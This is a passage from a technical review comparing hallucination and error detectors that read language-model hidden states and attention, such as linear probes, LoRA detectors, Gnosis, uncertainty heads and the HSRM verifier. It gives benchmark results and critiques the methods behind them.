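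### Linear probes against LoRA

Both kinds of detector for the two Llama models trained on the same set of about 25,000 labelled responses, which included short answers to trivia questions. The table gives each detector's AUROC and, in brackets, the share of errors it catches when its threshold is set to flag 10% of correct items.

| Test set | 8B, linear | 8B, LoRA | 70B, linear | 70B, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
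| LongFact | 0.854 (59%) | 0.894 (68%) | 0.867 (65%) | 0.905 (72%) |
| HealthBench, medical questions | 0.856 (58%) | 0.896 (68%) | 0.873 (65%) | 0.906 (71%) |
| TriviaQA, short answers | 0.918 (76%) | 0.965 (91%) | 0.948 (86%) | 0.983 (95%) |
| MATH, worked solutions | 0.845 (57%) | 0.885 (69%) | 0.864 (69%) | 0.875 (65%) |

On LongFact, LoRA added about 0.04 for both models. Three other models, each with only 2,000 training responses, gained between 0.04 and 0.06. The linear probe scored far higher than methods that need no training. The best of these on LongFact, which uses the probability of the chosen token, reached 0.760 on the 8B model. Semantic entropy, which samples ten continuations and measures how much their meanings differ, reached 0.719 and required much more computation.

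The linear probe's lead is less consistent on short answers and mathematics. For the 8B model, the uncertainty of the next-token distribution scored higher than the probe on TriviaQA, at 0.938, and semantic entropy scored slightly higher on MATH, at 0.852. All the TriviaQA scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers kept only questions that the model got right in all five attempts or wrong in all five.

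The detectors work on MATH even though it contains almost no entities, none of them trained on it, and each solution's score is just the highest score of any of its tokens. MATH is also the only benchmark where LoRA gives a mixed result. On the 70B model, LoRA raises AUROC from 0.864 to 0.875 but lowers the catch rate at 10% false alarms from 69% to 65%. This can happen because AUROC averages over all thresholds, and LoRA may improve the ranking in the middle of the range while worsening it at the top. The test had 500 problems, so four percentage points amount to at most 20 wrong solutions and probably far fewer. The drop may be due to chance, but there is no good evidence here that LoRA helps a user who can tolerate few false alarms in mathematics.

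Obeso and colleagues also tried asking the model in words whether a given sentence from its response contained a hallucination. This gave AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.89 on trivia but only 0.58 to 0.68 on long responses, and LoRA training on the same question barely helped. That is surprising because Kapoor and colleagues got their best results with LoRA and a worded question. Obeso and colleagues chose the wording before fine-tuning and acknowledge that optimizing the wording and the fine-tuning together might work better.

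The linear probe is also the weakest detector that could be attached to a frozen model, so some of LoRA's lead may come from greater capacity and not from changing the hidden states. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a small nonlinear network detects invented entities considerably better than a linear probe. Fujikawa and Sato (2026), in *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, reused the LongFact++ labels to judge whole responses. Their detector passes every frozen hidden state through a small trained layer, keeps the highest value of each feature across the response, and combines these values into one score, so it can use evidence from several tokens. On long responses from two models, it beat probes that read one fixed position, and in their tests it added a median of 0.5% to the response time. Neither experiment includes a LoRA trained on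 the same data, so it is still unknown how much of the 0.04 lead a better detector on a frozen model could recover.

### What the LoRA did to the model

For Llama 3.1 8B, Obeso and colleagues measured three side effects of leaving the LoRA on. MMLU accuracy measures how well the model retained its knowledge. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4.1 preferred the changed model's reply to the original's, so 50% means no difference. They averaged the KL divergence between the two models per token over the original model's replies to 750 prompts.

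They also tried two penalties in training, with a total loss of (1 − λ) × detector loss + λ × penalty. One penalty was the next-token prediction loss. The other was the KL divergence from the original model, which Kapoor and colleagues had found less useful than their symmetric version when the LoRA was off during generation.

| Detector | KL divergence | Win rate | MMLU | AUROC on LongFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
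| Linear probe | 0 | 50.0% | 70.9% | 0.8535 |
| LoRA, no penalty | 0.1048 | 35.9% | 63.4% | 0.8938 |
| LoRA, next-token penalty, λ = 0.01 | 0.0502 | 34.4% | 67.4% | 0.8938 |
| LoRA, next-token penalty, λ = 0.5 | 0.0610 | 47.2% | 72.1% | 0.8880 |
| LoRA, KL penalty, λ = 0.01 | 0.0506 | 32.5% | 67.6% | 0.8939 |
| LoRA, KL penalty, λ = 0.5 | 0.0046 | 52.8% | 71.2% | 0.8898 |

When trained without a penalty, the model lost 7.5 points on MMLU and its replies won only 35.9% of comparisons. The LoRA scores in the earlier table come from training with the next-token penalty at λ = 0.01, which did little better, so the model that reached the headline AUROC of 0.894 writes clearly worse replies than the original.

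The KL penalty at λ = 0.5 removes nearly all of this damage and costs little in detection:

Detection gain kept: (0.8898 − 0.8535) / (0.8938 − 0.8535) = 0.0363 / 0.0403 ≈ 90%

KL shift remaining: 0.0046 / 0.1048 ≈ 4%

The win rate of 52.8% does not show that the detector improved the model's writing. The win rate was 46.3% at λ = 0.9999, where the penalty lets the LoRA change almost nothing, and 53.3% at λ = 0.9. Differences this large suggest that the comparison is noisier than its stated margin of about two points. A LoRA with a strong KL penalty seems to have done no measurable harm to the 8B model on these two tests. The detection scores were measured on text that the original model wrote. With λ = 0.5 the changed model writes almost the same text, so its score should hold in use, but the unpenalised LoRA may do better or worse on its own altered replies.

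With a light penalty, some models began to express doubt in their replies, which may be a welcome side effect. The researchers saw this only with the probe on the last layer, and their examples are few and hand-picked. In one, a version of Llama 3.3 70B named the wrong referee for a match and then added that it could not confirm the name.

### How many flags are correct

Users mostly want to know whether a flagged name is really wrong, and even with an AUROC of 0.9, that depends on how common inventions are. On long responses, the best LoRA detectors catch about 70% of invented entities while flagging 10% of supported ones. If 100 of 1,000 entities are invented, such a detector flags 70 of those and 90 of the 900 supported ones, so 70 of its 160 flags (about 44%) are correct. If 300 are invented, 210 of its 280 flags (75%) are correct.

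A stricter threshold makes flags more reliable but misses more errors. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire, an interpretability company, tested such a detector in use. They trained probes on a frozen Gemma 3 12B, using LongFact++ prompts and labels from Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search. One probe finds where each checkable claim begins and ends, and another uses the hidden states across that span to estimate the chance that the claim is invented. With Gemini's own spans, the second probe reached an AUROC of 0.94. In live use, where it relied on the first probe's spans, 85% of its flags were correct and it caught 56% of the inventions. If one claim in ten were invented, those figures would imply a false-alarm rate of about 1%, far below the 10% in the example above. Gemma's average response contained about 64 checkable claims, so even a small change in that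 rate makes a noticeable difference to the reader.

Prasad and colleagues then used the flags to make the model reconsider its claims, and used other probes to reward good corrections and retractions in reinforcement learning. The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. The trained model without the probes running produced 10% fewer, and the untrained model, with the probes running and corrections inserted into its text, produced about 31% fewer. Training therefore helped, but about half of the reduction was possible without changing any weights. Training also lowered the model's MMLU score from 69.2 to 67.2 and changed its scores on nine other benchmarks by a point or less.

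### Stopping a doubtful answer

A system can also act on a flag by not answering. Obeso and colleagues tested this using LoRA detectors with the KL penalty at 0.5 on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that models often get wrong. If any token scored above a threshold, the system stopped and replied that it didn't know.

With a threshold of 0.5, Llama 3.3 70B went from attempting 76.1% of the questions to 19.1%, and the accuracy of its attempts rose from 27.9% to 50.4%. Per 1,000 questions, this means:

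| | Attempted | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitoring | 761 | 212 | 549 |
| Threshold of 0.5 | 191 | 96 | 95 |

The detector removed 83% of the wrong answers, but also 55% of the correct ones. The other four models lost between 46% and 71% of their correct answers. Qwen 2.5 7B had the worst result, with only 11.3% of its remaining answers correct. Obeso and colleagues consider the loss of correct answers too high for practical use, which seems right where users expect an answer to most questions. The loss might be acceptable where a wrong answer does much more harm than no answer, as long as someone can look up the missing answers.

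### Reading another model's text

The detectors described so far read the hidden states of the model that generated the text. Obeso and colleagues also trained a LoRA detector on each of their five models, using only that model's own labelled responses, and used it to score the responses of the other four. This requires the detector's model to process the finished text in an extra pass. AUROC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of the detector's AUROC on its own model's responses.

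The detectors did only slightly worse on text written by another model. This suggests that most of the signal comes from the text itself and how well it fits what the reading model has learned, rather than from a model's internal signs that it is guessing. Consistent with this, detectors on larger models did better on text from every model, and every detector did better on responses from smaller models. However, larger models also had larger LoRA matrices, which may explain part of their advantage. The experiment is also better evidence about LoRA than about linear probes, because LoRA can train a model to check facts in any text it reads.

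Gupta and Buscaldi (2026), in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, found a similar result with frozen hidden states. They trained classifiers to detect the first token of an invented passage and scored them by the area under the precision-recall curve, which suits rare events. On text by Mistral 7B, where chance is 0.005, the best classifier using Mistral's own hidden states scored 0.221. The best one using hidden states from SmolLM2, a smaller model (1.7 billion parameters) that read the same text, scored 0.242. They ran the test once, and it contained only 57 of these first tokens. Two of the five classifier designs did better with Mistral's states, so the result supports rough equality between the two models more than an advantage for SmolLM2.

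Transfer also reduces the labeling needed. A detector on Mistral Small 24B performed about as well, within 0.02 AUROC, when trained on Llama 3.1 8B's responses as when trained on Mistral's own. The labels record whether statements in a text are true, which doesn't depend on the model processing the text. After a model update, developers can therefore run the new model on the old responses and train a detector on the resulting hidden states, without a new round of web searches.

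### Other kinds of text

Transfer between tasks is less reliable. Linear probes trained only on long responses lost less than 0.05 AUROC on trivia questions compared with probes trained on trivia. Probes trained on trivia did worse on long responses, with a gap of about 0.10 that more trivia questions did not close. Short answers are much easier to label than long responses, which require web searches, but they are not a full substitute as training data.

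Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, tested the published LoRA detector for Llama 3.1 8B on six datasets they chose themselves. They used the prediction-rejection ratio, which measures how much average answer quality improves as the answers the detector rates least reliable are discarded. Discarding at random scores 0, and discarding in perfect order from worst to best scores 1. The detector averaged 0.38 on three datasets of short answers and −0.02 on three datasets of longer ones. A probe on the frozen model, trained on 1,800 examples from the same dataset it was tested on, scored 0.63 on the short answers and 0.32 on the longer ones. When the probe was trained on other datasets, its score on the longer answers also fell almost to chance.

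The detector fails on longer texts partly because the task is different. Two of the three sets are news summaries, and the third is answers to biomedical questions. These texts were graded by an automatic measure of agreement with a reference text, and a summary can be poor without containing an invented name. The result on TriviaQA is harder to explain, because the detector's training data included questions from it. The detector scored 0.37 there, while the probability the model gave to its own answer, which requires no training, scored 0.69. Obeso and colleagues had left out questions with inconsistent answers, which may account for some of the difference from their AUROC of 0.965.

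The position of the probe may also matter. Stacey and colleagues trained frozen probes at different depths of six models. A middle-layer probe scored 0.59 on the dataset it was trained on, and a last-layer probe scored 0.55. When both were trained only on a different kind of task, the middle-layer probe scored 0.20 and the last-layer probe 0.05. Obeso and colleagues placed their probes close to the end of the network, so moving them towards the middle would be an easy change to try before turning to LoRA.

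## Gnosis: predicting failure from hidden states and attention

Obeso and colleagues' linear probe scores each token from a single hidden state, but a worked solution in mathematics can run to thousands of tokens, and the signs of failure may lie in many of them. *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?* (Ghasemabadi and Niu, 2025) introduces Gnosis, a read-only adapter that uses the model's attention and its hidden states across the whole question and answer to produce one probability that the answer is correct. Gnosis scored well above a probe on the final token and, in most comparisons, above far larger judge models. The experiments do not establish the paper's conclusion that reliable signs of correctness are intrinsic to generation.

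### Compressing an answer to a fixed size

Each layer contains several attention heads, which are separate attention calculations that run in parallel. For every token, a head assigns a weight to that token and each earlier one. Written out as a table with one row and one column per token, these weights form an attention map. For a text of 12,000 tokens, one head's map has 144 million entries. The last-layer hidden states of Qwen3 1.7B, at 2,048 numbers per token, add another 25 million. Gnosis reduces all this to one probability in six steps:

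1. It pools the last-layer hidden states along the text until 192 positions remain, and a learned matrix reduces each position to 192 numbers. In a 12,000-token text, each position stands for about 62 tokens.
2. Small convolutions combine each position with its neighbours at several distances. Three self-attention blocks then combine information from all 192 positions, and a last attention layer condenses them into a single vector.
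3. It shrinks each attention map to a grid of 256 × 256 cells, using one layer in every five.
4. It summarises each grid in two ways. A small image-recognition network learns its own features, and a set of fixed statistics records how spread out the attention is, how much of it falls on nearby tokens and how fine-grained the pattern is.
5. It arranges the summaries in a table by layer and head, mixes them along the rows and columns, and condenses the table into a second vector.
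6. A small network combines the two vectors, and a sigmoid turns its output into the probability.

The hidden-state encoder has 2.6 million parameters and the attention encoder has 1.4 million. With the final network, the total is about 5 million, less than a third of the 17.4 million in the rank-16 LoRA that *Heirloom* describes for Qwen3 1.7B.

The amount of computation after the pooling does not depend on the length of the answer. Ghasemabadi and Niu measured a latency of 25 milliseconds both for answers of up to 12,000 tokens and for answers of up to 24,000. An 8-billion-parameter judge from the Skywork series took 930 milliseconds at the shorter limit and 2,465 at the longer one, or 37 and 99 times as long.

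These figures probably leave out some of the computation and memory Gnosis needs. Pooling has to read every entry of every attention map it uses, and doubling the text length quadruples the number of entries. Fast attention software also avoids storing the full map, which at two bytes per entry would take 288 megabytes per head for 12,000 tokens. A service that uses such software would have to compute the maps separately for Gnosis.

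### Training for $25

Ghasemabadi and Niu trained a separate copy of Gnosis for each of five frozen models: four from the Qwen3 family, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B. Each model wrote two solutions to each of about 14,000 competition-style mathematics problems and one answer to each of 40,000 trivia questions, for a total of about 68,000 answers per model. They removed answers with no valid final result and labelled the rest automatically by comparing the final result with the known answer.

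For gpt-oss-20B, generating the answers and training the adapter took about 12 hours on two A100 graphics processors and cost $25. Obeso and colleagues' labels for long responses, which needed web searches, cost roughly $15,000.

### Scores against a probe and outside judges

The tests used problems from three American mathematics competitions (AMC 12, AIME and HMMT), 18,000 trivia questions that were not in the training data, and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Gnosis had no training on MMLU-Pro. These are the AUROCs on the answers of Qwen3 1.7B:

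| Detector | Mathematics | Trivia | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gnosis | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Probe on the final answer token | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Uncertainty of next-token probabilities, no training | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Skywork judge, 8B | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.76 |

Gnosis also had about half the probe's calibration error (0.09 to 0.11, compared with 0.19 to 0.23). However, the probe may not be a strong baseline. It did worse on MMLU-Pro than a measure that needs no training, and Ghasemabadi and Niu tested it on only one of their five models.

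Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, asked to rate each answer from 0 to 1, did better than Gnosis in three cases: 0.90 against 0.87 on Qwen3 1.7B's trivia answers, 0.92 against 0.85 on gpt-oss-20B's mathematics answers, and 0.78 against 0.75 on gpt-oss-20B's MMLU-Pro answers. The mathematics gap is the largest and contradicts the paper's statement that Gnosis surpasses both kinds of large judge on complex mathematics. Gnosis led Gemini by 0.09 on gpt-oss-20B's trivia answers and by 0.07 to 0.11 on all three sets for the instruction-tuned Qwen3 4B.

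Some of the figures for the rival methods look like copying errors. One untrained method has the same five scores, to two decimals, for the mathematics answers of two models. The Skywork judge's five scores for the reasoning version of Qwen3 4B are almost identical on trivia and MMLU-Pro, although that model answered 54% of the trivia questions correctly and 72% of those in MMLU-Pro. Gnosis's scores show no such pattern, but its lead over these rivals is uncertain where their figures repeat.

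A larger problem is that the judges, Gemini and Skywork, had no training on these models' mistakes. Gnosis was trained on tens of thousands of graded answers from the same model it was judging, on trivia questions from the same collection as the test. It could therefore learn which topics that model tends to get wrong, information that Gemini and Skywork lacked. A fairer comparison would be with a text classifier trained on the same graded answers, or a LoRA trained through the model itself. Ghasemabadi and Niu tested neither, so their results can't show whether a richer read-only adapter closes the gap that Kapoor and colleagues found between a probe and LoRA.

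Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, ran a similar test with a text-only baseline. They trained a small transformer on the hidden states of Qwen3 4B and 8B, taken at intervals through long solutions to hard mathematics problems. The transformer reached an AUROC of 0.81 for both models. A classifier that used only eleven features of the visible text, such as the number of sentences and how often the solution checks or backtracks, reached 0.78 for the 4B model and 0.77 for the 8B model. The hidden states improved on this baseline, but by less than the 0.05 that the researchers had set in advance as the smallest gain they would count.

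Their adapter did not use attention maps, so Gnosis might have a larger lead over such a baseline. But Gnosis's mathematics test may also be easier to do well on using surface features. It mixes AMC 12 problems with much harder ones from AIME and HMMT, and a detector that only recognised the hard problems would score well above 0.5. Text length could also help, because attention to nearby tokens covers a thinner band of the shrunken map when the text is longer.

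The scores also exclude every answer without a valid final result. For most models and subjects this removed a small share, but for Qwen3 8B in mathematics it removed 36% of the attempts. Another 14% gave a wrong answer, so missing answers made up almost three quarters of that model's failures. Many of them were probably solutions that reached the limit of 12,000 tokens. Excluding missing answers is reasonable if the aim is to check finished ones, because a missing answer is easy to identify without a detector. The exclusion matters more if the aim is to stop hopeless attempts early, one of the uses Ghasemabadi and Niu propose.

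### What each part contributes

To see where the signal comes from, Ghasemabadi and Niu trained versions for Qwen3 1.7B that had only the hidden states or only the attention maps:

| Input | Mathematics | Trivia | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states only | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Attention maps only | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Both | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.80 |

Combining hidden states with attention maps raises the AUROC only in mathematics. On trivia, hidden states alone do as well, so a user who only wanted to check short factual answers could skip extracting the attention maps.

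Reading the whole sequence is not enough by itself to outperform the final-token probe. A simple network given the hidden states averaged over the entire text reached an AUROC of 0.82, compared with the probe's 0.86 in mathematics. The full hidden-state encoder reached 0.92, which fell to 0.85 without its self-attention blocks and to 0.89 without its convolutions. Doubling the encoder's width more than tripled its parameters without any gain.

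Reducing the attention maps from 256 × 256 cells to 64 × 64 lowered the attention encoder's AUROC from 0.92 to 0.68, while increasing them to 512 × 512 brought no improvement. Using only the first and last layers gave an AUROC of 0.64. The fixed statistics alone matched the learned features in mathematics, at 0.92, but scored lower on trivia, at 0.75 against 0.79.

### Uncertainty heads for single claims

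Shelmanov, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025), in *A Head to Predict and a Head to Question*, had already used attention to detect errors, but in individual claims within long responses. Their "uncertainty heads", which are separate from the model's attention heads, are read-only adapters of about 10 million parameters. For each token, the adapter takes the attention that every attention head in the model gives to the two preceding tokens, and the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. A small transformer processes these features across the response, with the claim's tokens marked. The adapter then averages the results over the marked tokens and produces a score.

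GPT-4o split the training responses into claims and labelled each one. The researchers don't mention a web search, so the labels reflect what GPT-4o learned in training. Labelling the roughly 58,000 claims in 3,300 biographies written by one model cost around $100.

They measured detection by the area under the precision-recall curve, where chance equals the share of false claims. After training only on biographies written by Mistral 7B, the detectors scored as follows on its text about four subjects:

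| Detector | Biographies | Movies | Books | Landmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Best method without training | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Azaria and Mitchell's network on hidden states | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| Uncertainty head | 0.66 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.34 |

The uncertainty head also had the best score on all four other subjects and tied or led on Russian, Chinese and German biographies, although its training text was all in English. It added 4.9% to generation time, compared with 4.7% for Azaria and Mitchell's network. Neither figure includes the time to divide the text into claims.

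Part of its lead came from the choice of input. An adapter using attention and token probabilities scored 0.642 on held-out biographies, while one with the same architecture using hidden states scored 0.582. Combining all three inputs gave only 0.589, which suggests overfitting, since that adapter had all the information available to the best one. Adapters that used hidden states began to overfit after one to three passes through the data, while those that used attention could sometimes train for ten or more.

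Gnosis showed the opposite pattern on trivia, where hidden states were far more useful than attention. The variety of the training data may explain this. Hidden states encode the subject of a text in detail, so an adapter trained on only 3,300 biographies can learn facts about those people that don't help with anyone else. Gnosis learned from 40,000 separate trivia questions, which makes such memorising less useful.

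The two adapters also use different parts of the attention maps. Shelmanov and colleagues found that attention to the immediately preceding token correlated most strongly with errors, and that looking back more than about five tokens did not help. For a 12,000-token text, each cell in Gnosis's grid covers about 47 × 47 tokens, so attention to the preceding token is combined with attention to other nearby tokens. Gnosis probably responds to the overall course of a long solution, while the uncertainty head responds to how the model wrote a particular phrase.

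### Warnings before the answer is finished

Ghasemabadi and Niu also applied Gnosis to unfinished answers. It was trained only on complete answers, but its pooling accepts text of any length. After seeing 40% of a mathematics solution, Gnosis scored as well as the final-token probe and the Skywork judge did on the full solution. On trivia, it was also close to its best score at 40%. A system could use these early predictions to stop a failing attempt or pass the question to a stronger model.

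In live use, however, nobody knows when an answer has reached 40% of its final length. *Geometric Signatures of Reasoning* (2026) therefore also reports tests after fixed numbers of tokens. Its classifier uses the shape of the path that the hidden states follow through a solution, and was tested on questions that did not appear in training. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the classifier's AUROC rose only from 0.90 after 20% of the solution to 0.91 at the end.

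Such a strong early signal may reflect the question more than the reasoning. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), a linear probe predicted whether two mathematics models would solve MATH problems before they wrote any of the answer, with AUROCs of 0.84 and 0.83. A classifier that used only word frequencies in the question reached 0.76 for both. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.787 from the first step of Qwen2.5 3B's solutions, 98% of the score for the full solution, though with only 89 examples. For Qwen2.5 7B, the gap between right and wrong solutions grew from 0.11 at the start to 0.38, so the pattern varies between models.

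The predictive signal could also come from the text already written. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) compares predictors that use the question and the first 48 tokens of the answer. A probe on hidden states beat a word-frequency classifier by 0.118, but a language model fine-tuned on the same text did about as well as the probe across different questions. The hidden states still carried a signal when two answers to the same question were compared, where the question's difficulty can't explain the difference. Early hidden states therefore seem to hold some information about the particular attempt, but a test that mixes easy and hard questions will exaggerate how much.

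Experiments by Subhnil and colleagues also suggest that early warnings rarely detect the mistake itself. They restarted wrong solutions from many points and counted how often the model still reached the right answer. In the largest group of solutions, the model almost never succeeded, even when it restarted from the beginning. In the next largest group, the model could still succeed until a particular step ruined the solution, and that step usually came late. A warning 40% of the way through such a solution would normally come before that step, so it would have to depend on something else, such as the difficulty of the problem or the approach the model chose at the start.

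Their probe also missed many wrong solutions at a threshold of 0.5. On Qwen3 8B, at the end of the solution, it still gave a probability of at least 0.5 of being correct to 81% of the solutions ruined by a single step and 47% of the wrong solutions that the model could still have rescued. The probe was well calibrated overall, but most solutions in the data were correct, so a calibrated score for a wrong one can easily stay above 0.5. Anyone using such a score to stop a model early would need a higher threshold and would lose some correct solutions. No single probe they tested located the fatal step better than a rule that used only the length of the solution.

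### A small model judging larger ones

Ghasemabadi and Niu used the Gnosis trained on Qwen3 1.7B to judge answers by larger Qwen3 models, without further training. On the reasoning version of Qwen3 4B, it reached AUROCs of 0.93 in mathematics, 0.86 on trivia and 0.81 on MMLU-Pro, compared with 0.96, 0.89 and 0.82 for a Gnosis trained on that model's own answers. On Qwen3 8B, it scored 0.84 on trivia, compared with 0.86 for a Gnosis trained on the 8B model's own answers, and both scored 0.83 on MMLU-Pro. Ghasemabadi and Niu infer that hallucination has a structure that stays the same across model sizes.

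That inference requires the adapter to have read the larger models' internals, which is hard to reconcile with the models' different dimensions. Qwen3 1.7B has 28 layers and hidden states of 2,048 numbers, according to *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026). *Structured but Silent* (2026) reports that Qwen3 8B has 36 layers, and kalomaze's *Reinforcement Learning for Knowledge Awareness* gives the width of its hidden states as 4,096. The first matrix in Gnosis's hidden-state encoder takes vectors of one fixed width, so an adapter for the smaller model can't process the larger model's vectors. Ghasemabadi and Niu mention no conversion between the two widths.

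A simpler explanation is that Qwen3 1.7B processed the larger model's text and Gnosis scored the resulting hidden states and attention. Ghasemabadi and Niu say they used the small model's adapter "as a reward model", and a reward model normally scores finished text. The released software works the same way. The sample code in *Gnosis*, the model card for the 8B version, has the model write an answer and then passes the question and answer back to it as text for scoring. This second pass reproduces the hidden states from the first, because they never depend on later tokens. If a different model wrote the answer, the scoring model produces its own hidden states as it processes the text. The 25 milliseconds probably do not include the time for this second pass.

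If this explanation is right, the result is evidence against the signal being intrinsic to generation. The small model did not write the answers and had no access to the larger model's internals, yet its adapter scored within 0.03 of the larger model's own adapter in every comparison given above. Anyone who can run the text through a suitable model would then have access to most of the signal. This is consistent with the finding by Obeso and colleagues that their detectors performed only slightly worse on another model's text.

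Qwen3 1.7B answered only 34% of the trivia questions correctly, against 62% for Qwen3 8B, so it must have lacked many of the facts needed to check the larger model's answers. Its adapter may instead have detected signs of doubt in the larger model's written reasoning, or identified questions about obscure subjects. Ghasemabadi and Niu also found that transfer worked best between models that write in a similar style, and worse from a reasoning model to one that answers directly. This pattern would be expected if the adapter depends on how the text is written.

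The remaining gap of up to 0.03 could come from information that only the larger model's hidden states contain, or from the larger model's better understanding of the text. Separating the two requires a text-only baseline trained on the same data. *HSRM* (Li and Zhu, 2026) included one when it used saved hidden states to choose among a model's candidate solutions.

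## Choosing among candidate solutions with a hidden-state reader

A detector that scores finished answers can also help a model give better ones. The model writes N solutions to the same problem, the detector scores each, and the user receives the one with the highest score. This is called *best-of-N selection*, and a detector used this way is usually called a verifier or a reward model.

Selection can succeed only if the model has written a correct solution. In tests by Li and Zhu, Llama 3.2 1B wrote at least one in eight attempts on 61.4% of problems from MATH-500, a set of competition-style mathematics problems. Their verifier picked a correct solution on only 30.1% of the problems, so a better verifier could have doubled the score without any change to the model.

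Most verifiers are language models that read each solution as text. A transformer does roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. If a model with 1.7 billion parameters writes a solution and a verifier with 7.6 billion reads it, the verifier does about 4.5 times as much arithmetic. Reading takes less than 4.5 times as long as writing, because the verifier can process all the tokens in parallel. But the verifier needs about 15 gigabytes of memory for its weights, and it has to read every candidate. A read-only adapter can instead reuse the hidden states that the smaller model computed while writing the solutions.

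### Ranking solutions by their step endings

Li and Zhu's verifier, HSRM (hidden-state reward model), uses one hidden state per reasoning step. It treats certain line breaks, such as a blank line or a new line after a full stop, as the end of a step, and takes the last-layer hidden state of the token just before each break. A learned matrix reduces each of these vectors to 256 numbers, a two-layer transformer combines information across the steps, and a final layer turns the average into one score. For Qwen3 1.7B, the verifier has 2.12 million parameters and each solution yields at most 100 vectors.

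To train it, Li and Zhu had the frozen model write 64 solutions to each training problem and labelled each solution by its final answer. Let C be the set of correct solutions to one problem, W the set of wrong ones, and s the verifier's score. The loss for that problem is

loss = (1 / (|C| |W|)) Σ_{i in C} Σ_{j in W} log(1 + e^(−(sᵢ − sⱼ)))

If a correct solution scores 2 and a wrong one scores 0, the pair adds 0.13 to the loss. Equal scores add 0.69, and reversing the scores adds 2.13. Two correct solutions never form a pair, so the verifier doesn't have to rank one above the other. Problems that the model always or never solves contain no pairs and drop out of training. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, an adapter trained with this loss reached 85.9% accuracy in best-of-8 selection for Qwen3 1.7B, compared with 83.9% when the same adapter was trained to classify each solution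 separately.

### Why question difficulty no longer helps

Suppose a model solves an easy problem in seven of eight attempts and a hard one in one of eight. A detector that only distinguishes the easy problem from the hard one might score every easy attempt 0.9 and every hard attempt 0.1. Its AUROC over all 16 attempts is 0.875, counting ties as half. But within either problem all its scores are equal, so its AUROC there is 0.5 and it can't help choose a solution.

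Li and Zhu therefore report the *within-problem AUROC*, which compares only solutions to the same problem and then averages over problems. Their loss also compares only solutions to the same problem. Anything that depends on the question alone shifts sᵢ and sⱼ equally and cancels out of the difference, so learning which questions are hard does not lower the loss.

HSRM's within-problem AUROC for Qwen3 1.7B is about 0.7 on GSM8K and 0.6 on MATH-500. Gnosis's 0.95 on the same model's mathematics answers is not comparable, because it is computed across all problems together. Even within a single problem, a reader can still rely on shortcuts such as a solution's length or hedged wording.

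### Hidden states against text

Li and Zhu tested HSRM on four sizes of Qwen3 and four benchmarks: GSM8K, MATH-500, AIME and OlympiadBench. Their main text-only baseline is a 55-million-parameter model that follows a design from *Learning to Rank Chain-of-Thought* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2025). HSRM matched or beat this baseline in 15 of the 16 settings. It also led in all six tests with Llama models, by 3.1 to 8.1 percentage points on GSM8K and 3.6 to 4.5 on MATH-500.

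To find out where the advantage came from, they varied the input while keeping the verifiers small. These are the results for Qwen3 1.7B on GSM8K:

| Input | Parameters | Best-of-8 accuracy | Within-problem AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 2.56 million | 82.2% | 0.519 |
| Final hidden state, last layer | 2.12 million | 86.1% | 0.691 |
| Step hidden states, last layer | 2.12 million | 86.3% | 0.714 |
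| Final hidden state, last four layers | 3.69 million | 86.3% | 0.715 |
| Step hidden states, last four layers | 3.69 million | 86.9% | 0.724 |
| Text and step hidden states, last four layers | 4.77 million | 86.2% | 0.707 |

The hidden-state versions differ little, and much of the variation between them is within the spread between training runs. The final hidden state alone gives most of the benefit. The verifier's size also matters little, since a version with 0.4 million parameters that averaged over the steps did about as well on GSM8K. The large gap is between verifiers that read hidden states and those that read text, and adding text to the hidden states brought no gain.

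However, the text encoder is a weak control. It started from random weights and had to learn to read mathematics from solutions to a few hundred problems. Its AUROC of 0.519 is close to guessing, so it learned almost nothing that helps with selection. The hidden states come from a model that could already read and write mathematics. They may be better only because they represent the text well, which another capable model's hidden states could also do. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that the hidden states hold information about the solution that another model couldn't get from the text. The failure of the combined version doesn't establish this either, because such a poorly trained text encoder has little to add.

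The 55-million-parameter comparison model has a similar handicap, and its size is misleading. Jiang and colleagues used GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. If Li and Zhu kept it, the table that assigns 768 numbers to each token takes up about 39 million of the parameters, leaving about 16 million to process the solution. Jiang and colleagues also trained on much more data, using 256 solutions per problem from each of five models. A stronger control would train a pretrained language model on the same labels, as *HIVE* (2026) does to detect hallucinations in diffusion language models.

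### How much selection gains

Simple rules that need no training can also choose a solution, for example by taking the shortest or the one to which the model gave the highest probability. The table gives HSRM's best-of-8 accuracy in per cent and, in brackets, its lead in percentage points over the best such rule:

| Test set | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 85.6 (+2.4) | 92.6 (+0.4) | 95.0 (+0.7) | 95.8 (+0.4) |
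| MATH-500 | 77.3 (+0.9) | 85.8 (−0.4) | 87.0 (+0.2) | 87.8 (+0.2) |
| AIME | 9.1 (+1.7) | 18.6 (0.0) | 17.7 (−1.6) | 21.7 (0.0) |
| OlympiadBench | 41.6 (+1.6) | 50.1 (+0.9) | 53.0 (+1.6) | 53.1 (+0.6) |

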